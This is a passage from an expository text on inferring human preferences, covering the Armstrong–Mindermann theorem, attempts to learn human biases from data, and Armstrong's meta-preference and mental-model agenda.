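The anti-greedy pair comes from a general recipe. Any planner p has a negative, −p, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), which flips the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), because the two sign flips cancel.

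Suppose the smoker from the last section always smokes when he is craving and never when he is calm, and that one evening has no effect on the next. The table compares the degenerate pairs with two others. In the first, which most people would find sensible, he would rather not smoke but is overcome by an urge. The second is the negative of that pair. Each reward entry lists the value of smoking, then the value of abstaining.

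| Pair | Rewards when craving | Rewards when calm | How the planner chooses | Best behaviour under these rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Follows his policy regardless | Anything |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest reward | What he does now |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Takes the lowest reward | The opposite of what he does now |
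| Sensible pair | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Takes the highest reward, after an urge adds 1.5 to smoking when he is craving | Never smoke |
| Negative of the sensible pair | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | Flips the signs, then does the same | Always smoke |

Under all five pairs, he smokes when craving and abstains when calm. A machine designed to help him would do something different under each.

### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann compared the simplicity of pairs using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a complete description of an object. A million-character string that repeats "01" has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the program would have to contain roughly the whole record. For a planner-reward pair, the program has to print both the planner and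 the reward function.

The argument starts from the shortest program that prints a compatible pair of planner and reward function. With an added instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, the program produces the person's policy. A further instruction puts that policy inside a planner that ignores its input and sets the reward to zero, which gives the indifferent pair. If the original program is a million bits long and the added instructions take 200 bits, the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Similar instructions turn the policy into the greedy or the anti-greedy pair. So the degenerate pairs are always close in length to the shortest explanation, however complicated the person is.

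The same reasoning applies to a sensible pair and its negative. A single instruction to flip both signs turns either into the other, so neither can be much longer than the other. Similarly, a routine that minimises penalties takes about as much code as one that maximises rewards, and the length of the code doesn't show whether its numbers stand for something good or bad.

Explanations that are close in length can still differ greatly in probability. The standard way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve an explanation's weight for each extra bit. A difference of 200 bits in a million is proportionally tiny, but it changes the weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰. If the sensible pair were the shortest by 200 bits, a machine using this rule would choose it over the indifferent one with near certainty. The reviewer who thought the simplicity argument was the main contribution had a related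 worry about the draft, in which the number of pairs that counted as "among the simplest" grew exponentially with a constant for which Armstrong and Mindermann had given no upper limit.

The proofs therefore show that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any pair that fits the behaviour can be. We can conclude that a preference for simplicity would lead a machine to the wrong pair only if we also know that the sensible pair is considerably longer.

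### The part that is a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a sensible pair, and anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem. The paper instead offers three kinds of support for the claim.

The argument begins with how much detail a sensible pair must contain. In a well-known experiment on *anchoring*, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible account of these people has to give the size of the effect in each case and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail. Under the greedy pair the smoker never makes an error, and under the anti-greedy pair he makes an error of the same size every time. Under the sensible pair he errs when craving but not when calm,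 and someone has to specify how strong the urge is. Any strength above 1 would have produced the same behaviour as the 1.5 in the table.

By itself, this shows only that the sensible pair is complicated. The person's policy is complicated too, and the degenerate pairs contain all of it, so the question is whether the sensible pair needs information that the policy does not supply.

The evidence that people disagree about rationality is more directly relevant to that. One study found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, on a choice between gambles called the Allais paradox, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also change what people report about their own values. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible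 pair contains information about whoever judged it sensible, such as their culture and what they had recently been told. This is probably their best argument, but it is not decisive. People might disagree because some of them are wrong, and the shortest pair could still match the judgement of those who are right.

Finally, they point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from errors. This is weak evidence that no such method exists, since people also took thousands of years to find the laws of motion.

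An analogy with physics suggests how the conjecture could be false. One could "explain" the history of the universe with a single law that lists everything that happens. We couldn't use that law to work out what would have happened otherwise, and it would not be the shortest explanation, because real physical laws compress the list enormously. Human behaviour may be similar. If brains really do contain something like goals and a faulty planner, the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour may use both, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer copies of the sensible one.

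But a brain is a product of evolution, with many interacting processes. Christiano thought that if there were a principled answer to what it optimises, it would most likely be reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour may not be divided into goals and planning. Even if it were, an observer would need some standard besides fit to behaviour and program length to recognise that its goals were the right ones. The reviewer who had called the assumption behind this step strong and unjustified found the researchers' reply convincing and raised the paper's score.

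### Changing the measure

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a very long program. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor of the language already knew it.

Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only those in which a few basic operations are short to write, such as applying a planner to a reward function or flipping two signs. Ordinary programming languages easily meet this condition. But there is no accepted general definition of a reasonable language, and they leave the cut-off to intuition.

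In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because rival explanations make different predictions and the data rule out the wrong ones. Compatible pairs always predict the same behaviour from the person, so more behavioural data cannot reduce any advantage the choice of language gives one pair over another.

Simplicity could also be measured by running time as well as length. The greedy pair looks wasteful on this measure, because its planner has to run the person's whole policy for each available action to check whether that action matches. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy pair can be just as fast if its planner can read the program for the reward function, because it can then find the policy inside and run it once. Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner doesn't work either,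 because zero is the simplest possible reward function and the greedy planner is about as simple as a planner can be.

Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This requirement would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half could divide the complexity in any proportion.

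Machine-learning engineers usually use *regularisation*, which penalises a model for being too complicated, rather than measuring Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. In his introduction to an essay where Armstrong presents the same argument, Shah notes that the proof does not clearly extend to every regularisation technique, but he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

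### Whether it matters in practice

One NIPS reviewer criticised the paper for reporting no experiments with people, and argued that existing methods perform well enough and come with some guarantees, even though they do not recover the true reward.

That is a fair description of inverse reinforcement learning as engineers use it. Google Maps learned useful route preferences from millions of journeys without concluding that drivers want to avoid their destinations. But the designers of such systems choose the planner in advance. A model that assumes drivers are Boltzmann-rational with a positive β excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, so the theorem does not apply. The success of these systems suggests that the assumption is close to correct for driving. Christiano made the same point about narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of error is good enough.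 He did not expect it to hold for designing a city or running a company.

The theorem applies to a machine that has to learn both what people want and how they err, as the systems researchers built in 2019 tried to do. Armstrong and Mindermann did not think the result was a reason for despair, because they saw many possible assumptions stronger than simplicity, which assumes too little, and weaker than Boltzmann rationality, which assumes too much.

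### Words and button presses are behaviour too

The theorem still applies if we ask the smoker what he wants, because it places no restriction on what counts as an action. One situation in his policy could be his doctor asking whether he wants to stop, with "yes" and "no" as the available actions. If he says yes, he may be telling the truth, or he may like smoking and also like to please his doctor. An anonymous questionnaire would leave the doctor out, but it would add another situation to his policy and another answer to explain. If he ticks yes again, he may be sincere, or he may enjoy thinking of himself as someone who is about to stop.

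The same applies to the ratings people give to train language models. The rater's situation is seeing two answers on a screen, and their action is clicking on one of them. If they click on the more flattering answer, they may want flattery, or the flattery may have fooled them.

A designer could try to filter out unreliable statements by training the machine on a database of known lies and half-truths. The essay *Normative assumptions* points out that a person has to label the statements in the database, and labelling is another way of answering a question. If people can mislead when they talk about their values, they can also mislead when they say which of their statements were honest. If different people do the labelling, their own biases affect which statements they label as honest.

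A complete policy also covers what the person would do after someone interfered with them. Armstrong illustrates this with a simple agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it presses a second button. The agent might want to press the first button, in which case the switch is like forced brain surgery. It might have wanted to press the second one all along, and the switch released it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may have changed which button gives it pleasure. All three accounts fit, even though we know everything about how the agent works. A person has much more internal detail to examine, and in an appendix about a poker player, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the details of someone's reasoning could help show what they want, if we knew what the parts meant.

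What people say can still be good evidence of what they want if a machine is designed to give it more weight than their habits, but someone also has to specify which statements count as sincere.

### How people read one another

In everyday life, people seem to do what the theorem rules out. They watch their friends and conclude that one is lazy and another is unhappy at work, and others often agree. Almost everyone who hears about the anchoring experiment regards the effect as a bias rather than a preference for paying prices close to numbers one has just heard.

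*Normative assumptions* looks for the source of this agreement by varying that experiment. In the original, a person hears a random number and then offers more or less for a product. In a second, imagined version, the seller first compliments or insults the buyer, and the offer moves by the same amount. In a third, the buyer also knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. The essay classes the first shift as a bias, the third as perfectly rational and the second as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same in all three, so these classifications rest on a belief that random numbers should not matter to a buyer while insults and reputation may. The essay therefore describes rationality as mainly a theory about what doesn't matter.

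The obvious test of irrationality, the *money pump*, depends on a similar belief. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which a person accepts, that leaves them with the goods they started with but less money. Calling this a mistake requires a view about the sorts of things people care about because, as a commenter on the essay observed, someone who enjoyed making the trades would just be paying for entertainment.

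Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, even though people often succeed in judging what others want. Someone who relied only on a friend's behaviour and a preference for simple explanations could not work out what the friend wanted. People do reach conclusions, and often the same ones, so they must share what the researchers call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These shared assumptions explain why people agree, but some of them could be wrong. The researchers proposed looking for the smallest set of such assumptions that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

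## The 2019 attempt to learn human errors from data

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a machine needs some assumption about the mistakes people make, but not how strong that assumption has to be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues looked for assumptions weak enough that a machine could learn the mistakes themselves from data.

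The 2019 paper gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student presumably underestimated the work. But a machine whose only model of error is hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. A machine that learned its model of error from many such cases might learn that people underestimate the work, even if no designer had thought of it.

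### What they assumed

They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. The machine therefore can't use a different planner for each task, and must find one that fits the person's behaviour in thousands of tasks, each with its own layout and rewards. A single planner could still do this by storing a list of what the person does in every task, as the indifferent planner does, so the planner must also be simple. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that in practice this meant using one neural network for all the tasks, because neural networks tend towards simple solutions.

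Some degenerate explanations are both simple and the same everywhere. For a competent person, one is the negative of the true pair, in which the planner seeks the lowest reward and the goals are reversed. Another is a version of the greedy pair, in which the person looks only one step ahead and each place on the way to the goal is slightly more rewarding than the last. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two assumptions.

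The *near-optimal* assumption is that the person's planner makes close to the best possible decisions. This excludes the planner that seeks the lowest reward, the planner that looks one step ahead, and the indifferent planner, because all three are far from optimal.

The *known-reward* assumption is that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. If the observer knows that a place is worth 1 to the person, and the person walks there, then a planner that seeks the lowest reward doesn't fit the behaviour. This assumption doesn't require the person to be competent. If someone reliably walked away from places they were known to want, the observer would correctly learn a perverse planner.

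Both versions assume that a person plans the same way across tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have special habits for particular kinds of task. It also leaves out people who are still learning. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out this limit in earlier work on learning people's errors.

### Training a planner and running it backwards

The standard way to compute an optimal policy for a small task is *value iteration*. It starts with a rough value for every action in every state and repeatedly updates them all by the rule

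Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′),

where T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum runs over all the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each round of updates takes account of rewards one step further away.

Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, a neural network built to carry out a calculation similar to value iteration, in their case for ten rounds. It takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. The network has adjustable numbers called weights in place of the true probabilities used in value iteration, and changing the weights changes how it plans. For example, suitable weights can make it plan like an overconfident person, who treats moves as more likely to succeed than they are.

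The network is also *differentiable*, meaning that a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would change the resulting policy. It can then make many small changes that each bring the policy closer to what the person did. This method can train the planner, by adjusting the weights while the rewards stay fixed, or infer the person's rewards from their behaviour, by adjusting the rewards while the weights stay fixed.

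With known rewards, the method has three steps:

1. Take 7,000 tasks for which both the person's policy and their rewards are available, and adjust the weights until the network reproduces the policies.
2. Freeze the weights.
3. In each of 1,000 other tasks, adjust a guess at the rewards until the frozen network produces the person's policy.

Without known rewards, the method starts from an artificial agent that makes no errors:

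1. Generate 7,000 random tasks with random rewards and compute the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network to reproduce these optimal policies.
3. Freeze the weights and infer provisional rewards from the person's policies in 8,000 tasks.
4. Unfreeze the weights and adjust them together with the rewards, so that the network fits the person better.

The planner learns human errors only in the last step. In that step, only its starting point keeps it near optimal, so how far it drifts depends on technical settings such as the length of training. Filan suggested penalising the network for moving away from the optimal weights, and Shah agreed that this would probably be easier to control.

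### Twelve simulated people on a grid

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on simulated people, whose true rewards they knew. Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The simulated person could stay put or move in four directions, and sometimes slipped sideways when moving.

One simulated person was optimal and five made systematic errors. The myopic one saw only nearby rewards. The overconfident one took shortcuts beside large penalties, and the underconfident one made long detours to avoid them. The other two were hyperbolic discounters, one naive and one sophisticated, like those Evans and colleagues had modelled. The researchers also made a version of each of the six that chose actions with Boltzmann noise.

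They scored each method by computing the best policy for the rewards it inferred and measuring the true reward that policy collected, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents and used it to infer the rewards without learning anything about the person's errors. They also tried replacing the network with an exact calculation that did not account for the biases. The table shows the average results.

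| Model of the person | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, started near optimal and then adjusted | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

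Learning the planner gave the best average results. Its main advantage was robustness, since each fixed assumption did badly on the people it didn't suit. The gains were largest for noisy discounters. For the naive ones among them, the known-reward method recovered 98.5 per cent of the reward, compared with 77.3 per cent for the Boltzmann assumption.

The known rewards helped less than Shah had expected. The method that used them did about three points better on average than the near-optimal method. For overconfident people it did slightly worse, perhaps because it had to learn a planner from scratch, while the near-optimal method started with a good one.

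Shah and colleagues reached a mixed verdict because the network approximated exact planning poorly. When the person was optimal, the exact calculation recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward and the known-reward method 86.9 per cent. For the six people without noise, learning the errors was barely better than assuming optimality, but replacing the network with the exact calculation gained nine points. They concluded that the loss from approximate planning "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the biases, and that for now machines would need a middle ground between learning from data and using known human biases.

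The results for noisy people make that conclusion less clear. On the Boltzmann-rational person, the exact calculation recovered only 8.7 per cent, so exact planning was better only when the designer was right about the noise. The results don't include an exact planner designed for noisy people, which would have been the fairest comparison.

A method could also score well on the test without modelling bias. Shah told Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. Someone who reaches that square reveals which one it is, however odd the route, so the exact calculation scored 96.1 per cent on naive discounters without any model of temptation. The experiment is weaker evidence about errors that keep people from their goals altogether, as addiction may do to the smoker.

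### The best predictor knew least about the goals

The researchers also trained the planner and the rewards together to fit the behaviour, without the near-optimal start. The inferred rewards then recovered 2.6 per cent of the maximum, about as much as expected from rewards chosen at random.

Yet the version without the near-optimal start was the best at predicting behaviour. The researchers moved the walls, kept the true rewards the same and compared each method's predictions with what each person did. For the optimal person, this version predicted 72.4 per cent of actions correctly, the known-reward method 62.0 per cent, and the exact calculation only 25.7 per cent, although it had recovered nearly all the reward. The order was the same for all twelve people. High scores were hard to get because several actions are often equally good.

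The problem from the 2018 theorem appears here in an ordinary piece of machine learning. A designer who chose the method with the best predictions, even in new layouts, would have chosen the one whose rewards were useless.

### Stronger networks

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, removed the approximate planner. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where both were available. When they reran the 2019 grid experiment with the same total of 7,000 known-reward tasks, their method came close to the maximum and equalled or beat the 2019 known-reward method for every type of person. They suspect the 2019 method lost accuracy because it first learned a planner and then had to run it backwards.

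So the engineering obstacle has been overcome on the original test, at least for a machine with known rewards. But the solution was to stop learning planners, and the network provides no separate description of a person's errors to inspect.

The method also works outside grids. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it at a destination, but the demonstrator only reached towards the destination and never touched the object. A score of 0 meant that the object ended no closer to the destination than it started, and 1 meant that it arrived. A robot trained on the inferred rewards averaged 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards and zero or below for robots that used standard imitation methods. In a simpler reaching task, the method even learned from a demonstrator who always reached for the mirror image of the goal, because it had used the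 known rewards in training to learn how to reverse the error.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, their method approaches the best inference that the behaviour allows as the training data grow. The method needs many labels, and the people it is later applied to must behave like those in training. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled states in each. When there were 80 tasks with 100 labels in each and the demonstrator was more erratic, the score for moving the object fell to 0.02. A simulator can supply labels easily, but Schwarzer and colleagues describe the case where someone has to estimate the rewards as an important open problem.

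Other researchers still use a planner, but a much better one. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, took a network already trained to drive and hid some of the vehicles from it, to imitate a driver who hasn't noticed them. They then used about twelve minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers, in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, to infer what that driver tended to notice. This shows that a large pretrained network can serve as the planner in a realistic setting. But Banerjee and colleagues assumed that they knew the drivers' rewards, and they listed the three possible habits of attention in advance. They left the 2019 study's problem, inferring rewards and biases together, to future work.

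*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a more modest approach for language models, which keeps the Boltzmann formula but sets β separately for each human judgement, according to how reliable that judgement is expected to be. This avoids having to learn a whole planner, but the designer needs a way to tell which judgements are likely to be less reliable.

### Where known rewards could come from

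Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, consider asking volunteers for examples of their behaviour together with their reward functions. The experimenters would have to infer those reward functions from what the volunteers did or said. If they were wrong about which errors affected those actions or statements, they would stay wrong about the volunteers' preferences. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people, for whom the researcher writes the reward function and then generates the behaviour.

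An experimenter can instead assign the goal. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave seven people reward functions to pursue on a grid with slippery controls. They estimated each person's β from four of the reward functions and used that estimate to infer the fifth. The estimated β worked better than a default of 1 when people steered through the grid themselves, and no worse when they only compared two routes. They acknowledge assuming that one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head.

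People may make different errors when pursuing their own goals than when pursuing goals they were given. A smoker could follow instructions perfectly in a grid task and still give in to a craving. Real payments would give people a personal stake, and Filan suggested paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they should be worth exactly twice as much to a person as one, whereas doubling a sum of money doesn't generally double its value to them. Experimenters would therefore know the relative value of each payment, provided that the person cares only about the tickets during the experiment.

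An experimenter can also interfere with the rewards. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed with unknown probabilities, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the person notices every success but mistakes two failures in five for successes, so that the option seems to succeed 70 per cent of the time. This person behaves exactly like an unbiased person with the same initial beliefs whose option really succeeds 70 per cent of the time, so no network, however powerful, could distinguish the two people by their choices alone.

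The observer can more easily detect confirmation bias, in which a person discounts failures of an option they already believe in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give it up, but a biased person who is confident enough in it will keep choosing it. The same test can reveal nothing about some fixed biases, such as a tendency to overlook successes while noticing every failure. The test also works only if the person wants the option to succeed, since someone who kept choosing it for another reason would appear biased.

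In many tasks, a designer can use common sense to specify the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues cite researchers who estimated people's driving skill by assuming that drivers don't want to hit obstacles. Few would dispute this, but it is still a judgement about what drivers want, made before looking at their behaviour. The known-reward assumption lets a designer make such judgements where they are easy, then apply the results to harder cases by assuming that people plan similarly there. To check that people make the same errors in the harder cases, the designer would need to know what they want in those cases too.

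The designer could directly label some of the smoker's evenings with rewards. A network will learn that his smoking is an error if the labels give abstaining the higher reward, and that he is doing what he wants if they favour smoking.

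## Meta-preferences and a person's own mental models

In every proposal so far, someone other than the smoker decides whether his evening cigarette is a mistake. An economist decides by deleting choices from the record, and a designer decides by writing a planner or labelling the smoker's evenings. But the smoker himself may wish he didn't want to smoke. A machine could then adopt his standard, count the craving as the error and help him stop. His wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or about how to settle conflicts among them.

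### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will centres on people's desires about their own desires. He was most interested in *second-order volitions*, in which someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example of someone who wants to want to concentrate on their work.

Frankfurt imagined two addicts, each of whom wants the drug and also wants to refrain. Both may take the drug equally often, but the unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to refrain, while the other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. According to a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, the unwilling addict can say that what moves him to take the drug is "a force other than his own". The wanton can't say this because he hasn't taken a side.

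Economists usually give each person a single ranking of options. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) argued that one ranking could not serve all the purposes they used it for. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), Sen thought John Harsanyi had made progress by giving each person two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but saw that this left no basis for choosing when the two conflict. Sen proposed ranking the rankings themselves. The smoker might have one ranking that puts smoking first and another that puts abstaining first, and think it better to live by the second, even if he acts on the first every night.

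Frankfurt stipulates what each addict in his examples wants at each level, but a machine would have to find this out. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda describes how a machine might do so and how it could combine the results into a single account of what a person wants.

### Finding preferences inside mental models

After proving with Mindermann that behaviour cannot identify preferences, Armstrong looked for them in the mental models people use to picture situations and judge them. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said that people's actions and statements can both misrepresent what they want, but that what they want at a given moment is whatever they are picturing as the better option. Someone who lies about their preferences generally knows it, because what they say differs from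 what they are picturing. Armstrong acknowledged that equating what people want with what they picture as better is a normative assumption, which the facts about brains don't force anyone to accept.

The basic unit of the agenda is the *partial preference*, a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect. Someone going to the cinema may imagine going with a friend and going alone, and prefer going with the friend. This comparison leaves out nearly everything else in the world, so it doesn't show what the person would want in other circumstances. Each partial preference also has a weight representing how strongly the person feels about it.

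In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong lists three ways to infer these mental models. The first is to examine the thinking itself, perhaps with brain imaging. The second is to look for regret and surprise, which show that events didn't match what the person had pictured. The third is to trust some statements, depending on the conditions in which they were made. For example, a sober, relaxed person confiding in an impersonal computer is more likely to be truthful than an insecure employee on stage in front of the whole office.

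Only direct examination can distinguish two people who would behave identically in every situation. Regret and candid statements are part of a person's policy, so someone has to specify which behaviour counts as regret and when people speak candidly. Armstrong expected people to do this by consulting their own mental models.

A person makes very few comparisons at any given moment, so the machine has to ask about others. A long conversation can create a preference that didn't exist before, so the agenda uses *one-step hypotheticals*, short questions that take people only a little way from their present state of mind. A machine may ask someone to imagine being in space with their family, but it may not tell them a long story that could change their opinions. The agenda gives less weight to answers about very unfamiliar situations.

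The questions also protect against taking an answer too literally. *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known* describes a person who tells a machine that they want money and, when it checks, says they are sure. A machine that assumed people know their own reward functions would start maximising the person's money. One that treated the answer as a simplified report of a mental model would ask whether the person would still want money without the things that usually go with it, for example if they could buy nothing and everyone despised them.

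### Combining the pieces

The machine then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to situations the person has not considered, and combines the groups into one *utility function*, which plays the same role as a reward function but can depend on the whole history of the world and of the person. Armstrong gave every step a default so that the procedure always reaches an answer, but strong meta-preferences can change many of the defaults.

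By default, the procedure takes a weighted sum of preferences about the world. Preferences about what sort of person to be, such as wanting to believe only the truth, seemed more fragile to Armstrong, so he combined them using a smoothed minimum. This way, satisfying one very well cannot make up for abandoning another.

He told the Future of Life Institute that the default does not favour long-term preferences over short-term ones, although people's meta-preferences often do. His example was wanting to be thin but also wanting to eat a delicious piece of cake now. Suppose someone gives eating the cake a weight of 3 and the benefit to their figure from refusing it a weight of 2. The default is then to eat the cake. But suppose they also want long-term goals to count for more than passing urges, with a strength m between 0 and 1. One simple rule would multiply the weight of the long-term preference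 by 1 + m and the weight of the urge by 1 − m.

| Strength of the meta-preference (m) | Weight of eating the cake | Weight of staying thin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | Eat |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | Eat |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | Refuse |

The result changes when m passes 0.2. A strong urge outweighs a weak meta-preference, as Armstrong intended. He did not want someone's vague wish to live up to some standard to override their love for a particular person.

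Another reasonable rule, however, would raise only the weight of the preference the person endorses. At m = 0.3, the urge would then have a weight of 3 and the endorsed preference 2.6, so the person should eat the cake. The result also depends on how the preferences are combined. If the person can eat part of the slice, and each preference is satisfied in proportion, adding the preferences up by their original weights favours eating all of it. Maximising the satisfaction of the less satisfied preference favours eating half. The person's two preferences and one meta-preference don't determine which calculation is right.

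People can also have meta-preferences about the calculation, such as wanting their values to be simple. These can produce loops: "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so a procedure that gave extra weight to simple preferences would strengthen it, and then favour simplicity even more. The agenda avoids this by arranging meta-preferences in levels, so that each affects only preferences at lower levels. It leaves the problem of preferences that refer to themselves unsolved.

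Armstrong didn't think people have utility functions now. He wanted to construct one because inconsistent preferences tend to drift. If someone's preferences among three desserts form a cycle, the dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers. He feared that a person's values could similarly drift into ones nobody had chosen.

Armstrong was also wary of *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their preferences and meta-preferences until none of them conflict. Someone who wanted nothing would have no conflicts to resolve, so consistency doesn't guarantee that people's final preferences resemble their original ones. He preferred a messier result that stayed close to the original preferences.

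### Why Alice calls

A small case is the easiest way to assess Armstrong's claim that mental models can reveal what behaviour hides. In *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, Alice is in the last round of a poker hand against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has raised and has been playing confidently. Alice can call (match his bet) or fold (give up the hand).

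Alice may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want him to win, hoping he will be in a good mood later. She may judge the hand by her own strong cards, or take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair.

| What Alice wants | She thinks she has the better hand | She thinks Bob has the better hand |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Call | Fold |
| To please Bob by losing | Fold | Call |

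If she calls, she may want the money and expect to win, or want to please Bob and expect to lose. Her earlier play may not show which, because she could have played hard all evening so that Bob would enjoy beating a worthy opponent. Asking her may not settle it either, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about both poker and attraction.

*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* supposes that we can read the program in her head. It calculates

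P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂,

where h₁ estimates her chance of winning from the cards she can see, h₂ estimates it from Bob's manner, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much she relies on the cards. Suppose h₁ is 0.99 and h₂ is 0.2. One Alice has a = 1 and calls when P is above one half. Another has a = 0 and calls when P is *below* one half. Both call, but the first is trying to win and the second is trying to lose. Reading the program separates two goals that her action cannot.

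This works only if h₂ means what its description suggests. All we know from the program is that h₂ turns Bob's manner into a number. If Alice thinks Bob tends to bluff, his confidence suggests a weak hand, and 0.2 could be *his* chance of winning. The second Alice would then be calling because she expects to beat him, so we would infer the opposite goal from the same code and action.

More detail about the program can support one reading over the other. If h₂ changes in the right direction whenever Bob reveals his cards, or rises when Alice's own cards are better, it is probably an estimate of her chances. Armstrong thinks that when a program is rich enough and well enough connected to the world, only a few interpretations of its parts make sense. He proposes testing these interpretations by prediction. If someone says that a pattern of brain activity stands for hunger, but it appears only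 when the person is having sex, the interpretation is wrong.

The same approach can help with people who are bad at what they are trying to do. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "aquatic" to make Alice pick "dolphin", but she picks "New York" because it is on the coast. Her model of how Bob connects words gets worse with every round, so she might seem to be losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks we could still say she is trying and failing if this faulty model is part of a larger one she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob.

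Tests like these can show what a symbol refers to, but they don't fully determine what Alice wants. Suppose we establish that P is her estimate of her own chance of winning and that she calls when it is low. She may want to lose, or she may want to win but have the comparison the wrong way round, as in the sign-flipped pairs of the 2018 proof. To rule out the second possibility, we have to assume that the comparison reflects her goal rather than a mistake in how she pursues it.

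In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes "black-box" knowledge of an agent's complete policy from "white-box" knowledge of its internal mechanisms. Alice's program is a convenient white box because it has few parts and one of them compares outcomes. A complete description of a brain might contain no part that corresponds to a preference. Infante and colleagues had a similar doubt about the rational agent that economists imagine inside each person.

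### Trouble with people's own standards

The agenda relies heavily on what people say when asked to compare two situations, and those answers are unstable. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that the answers depend on the wording and order of questions, and on whether people have to choose between options, rate them or price them. In a classic experiment, people liked a medical treatment better when researchers described its results as the probability of survival rather than the equivalent probability of death. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences helps to form those preferences.

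Armstrong proposed using this instability. A machine could consider how someone would answer the same question after hearing the arguments in different orders, or after more or less time to think. It could treat the answers as the person's considered view if they mostly agreed, and give them little weight if they varied widely. He expected people like himself to agree on whether saving lives should outweigh most other considerations in medicine, and to disagree widely about how to value populations of different sizes.

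This would reduce the effect of how a question happens to be worded, but it wouldn't correct a bias that appears under every wording, and culture can produce such biases. If Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, as in the study Armstrong and Mindermann cited, each group may give stable answers about which of its own impulses are irrational. The machine would then build different standards of rationality into the two groups' values, and nothing in the procedure would show whether either group was wrong.

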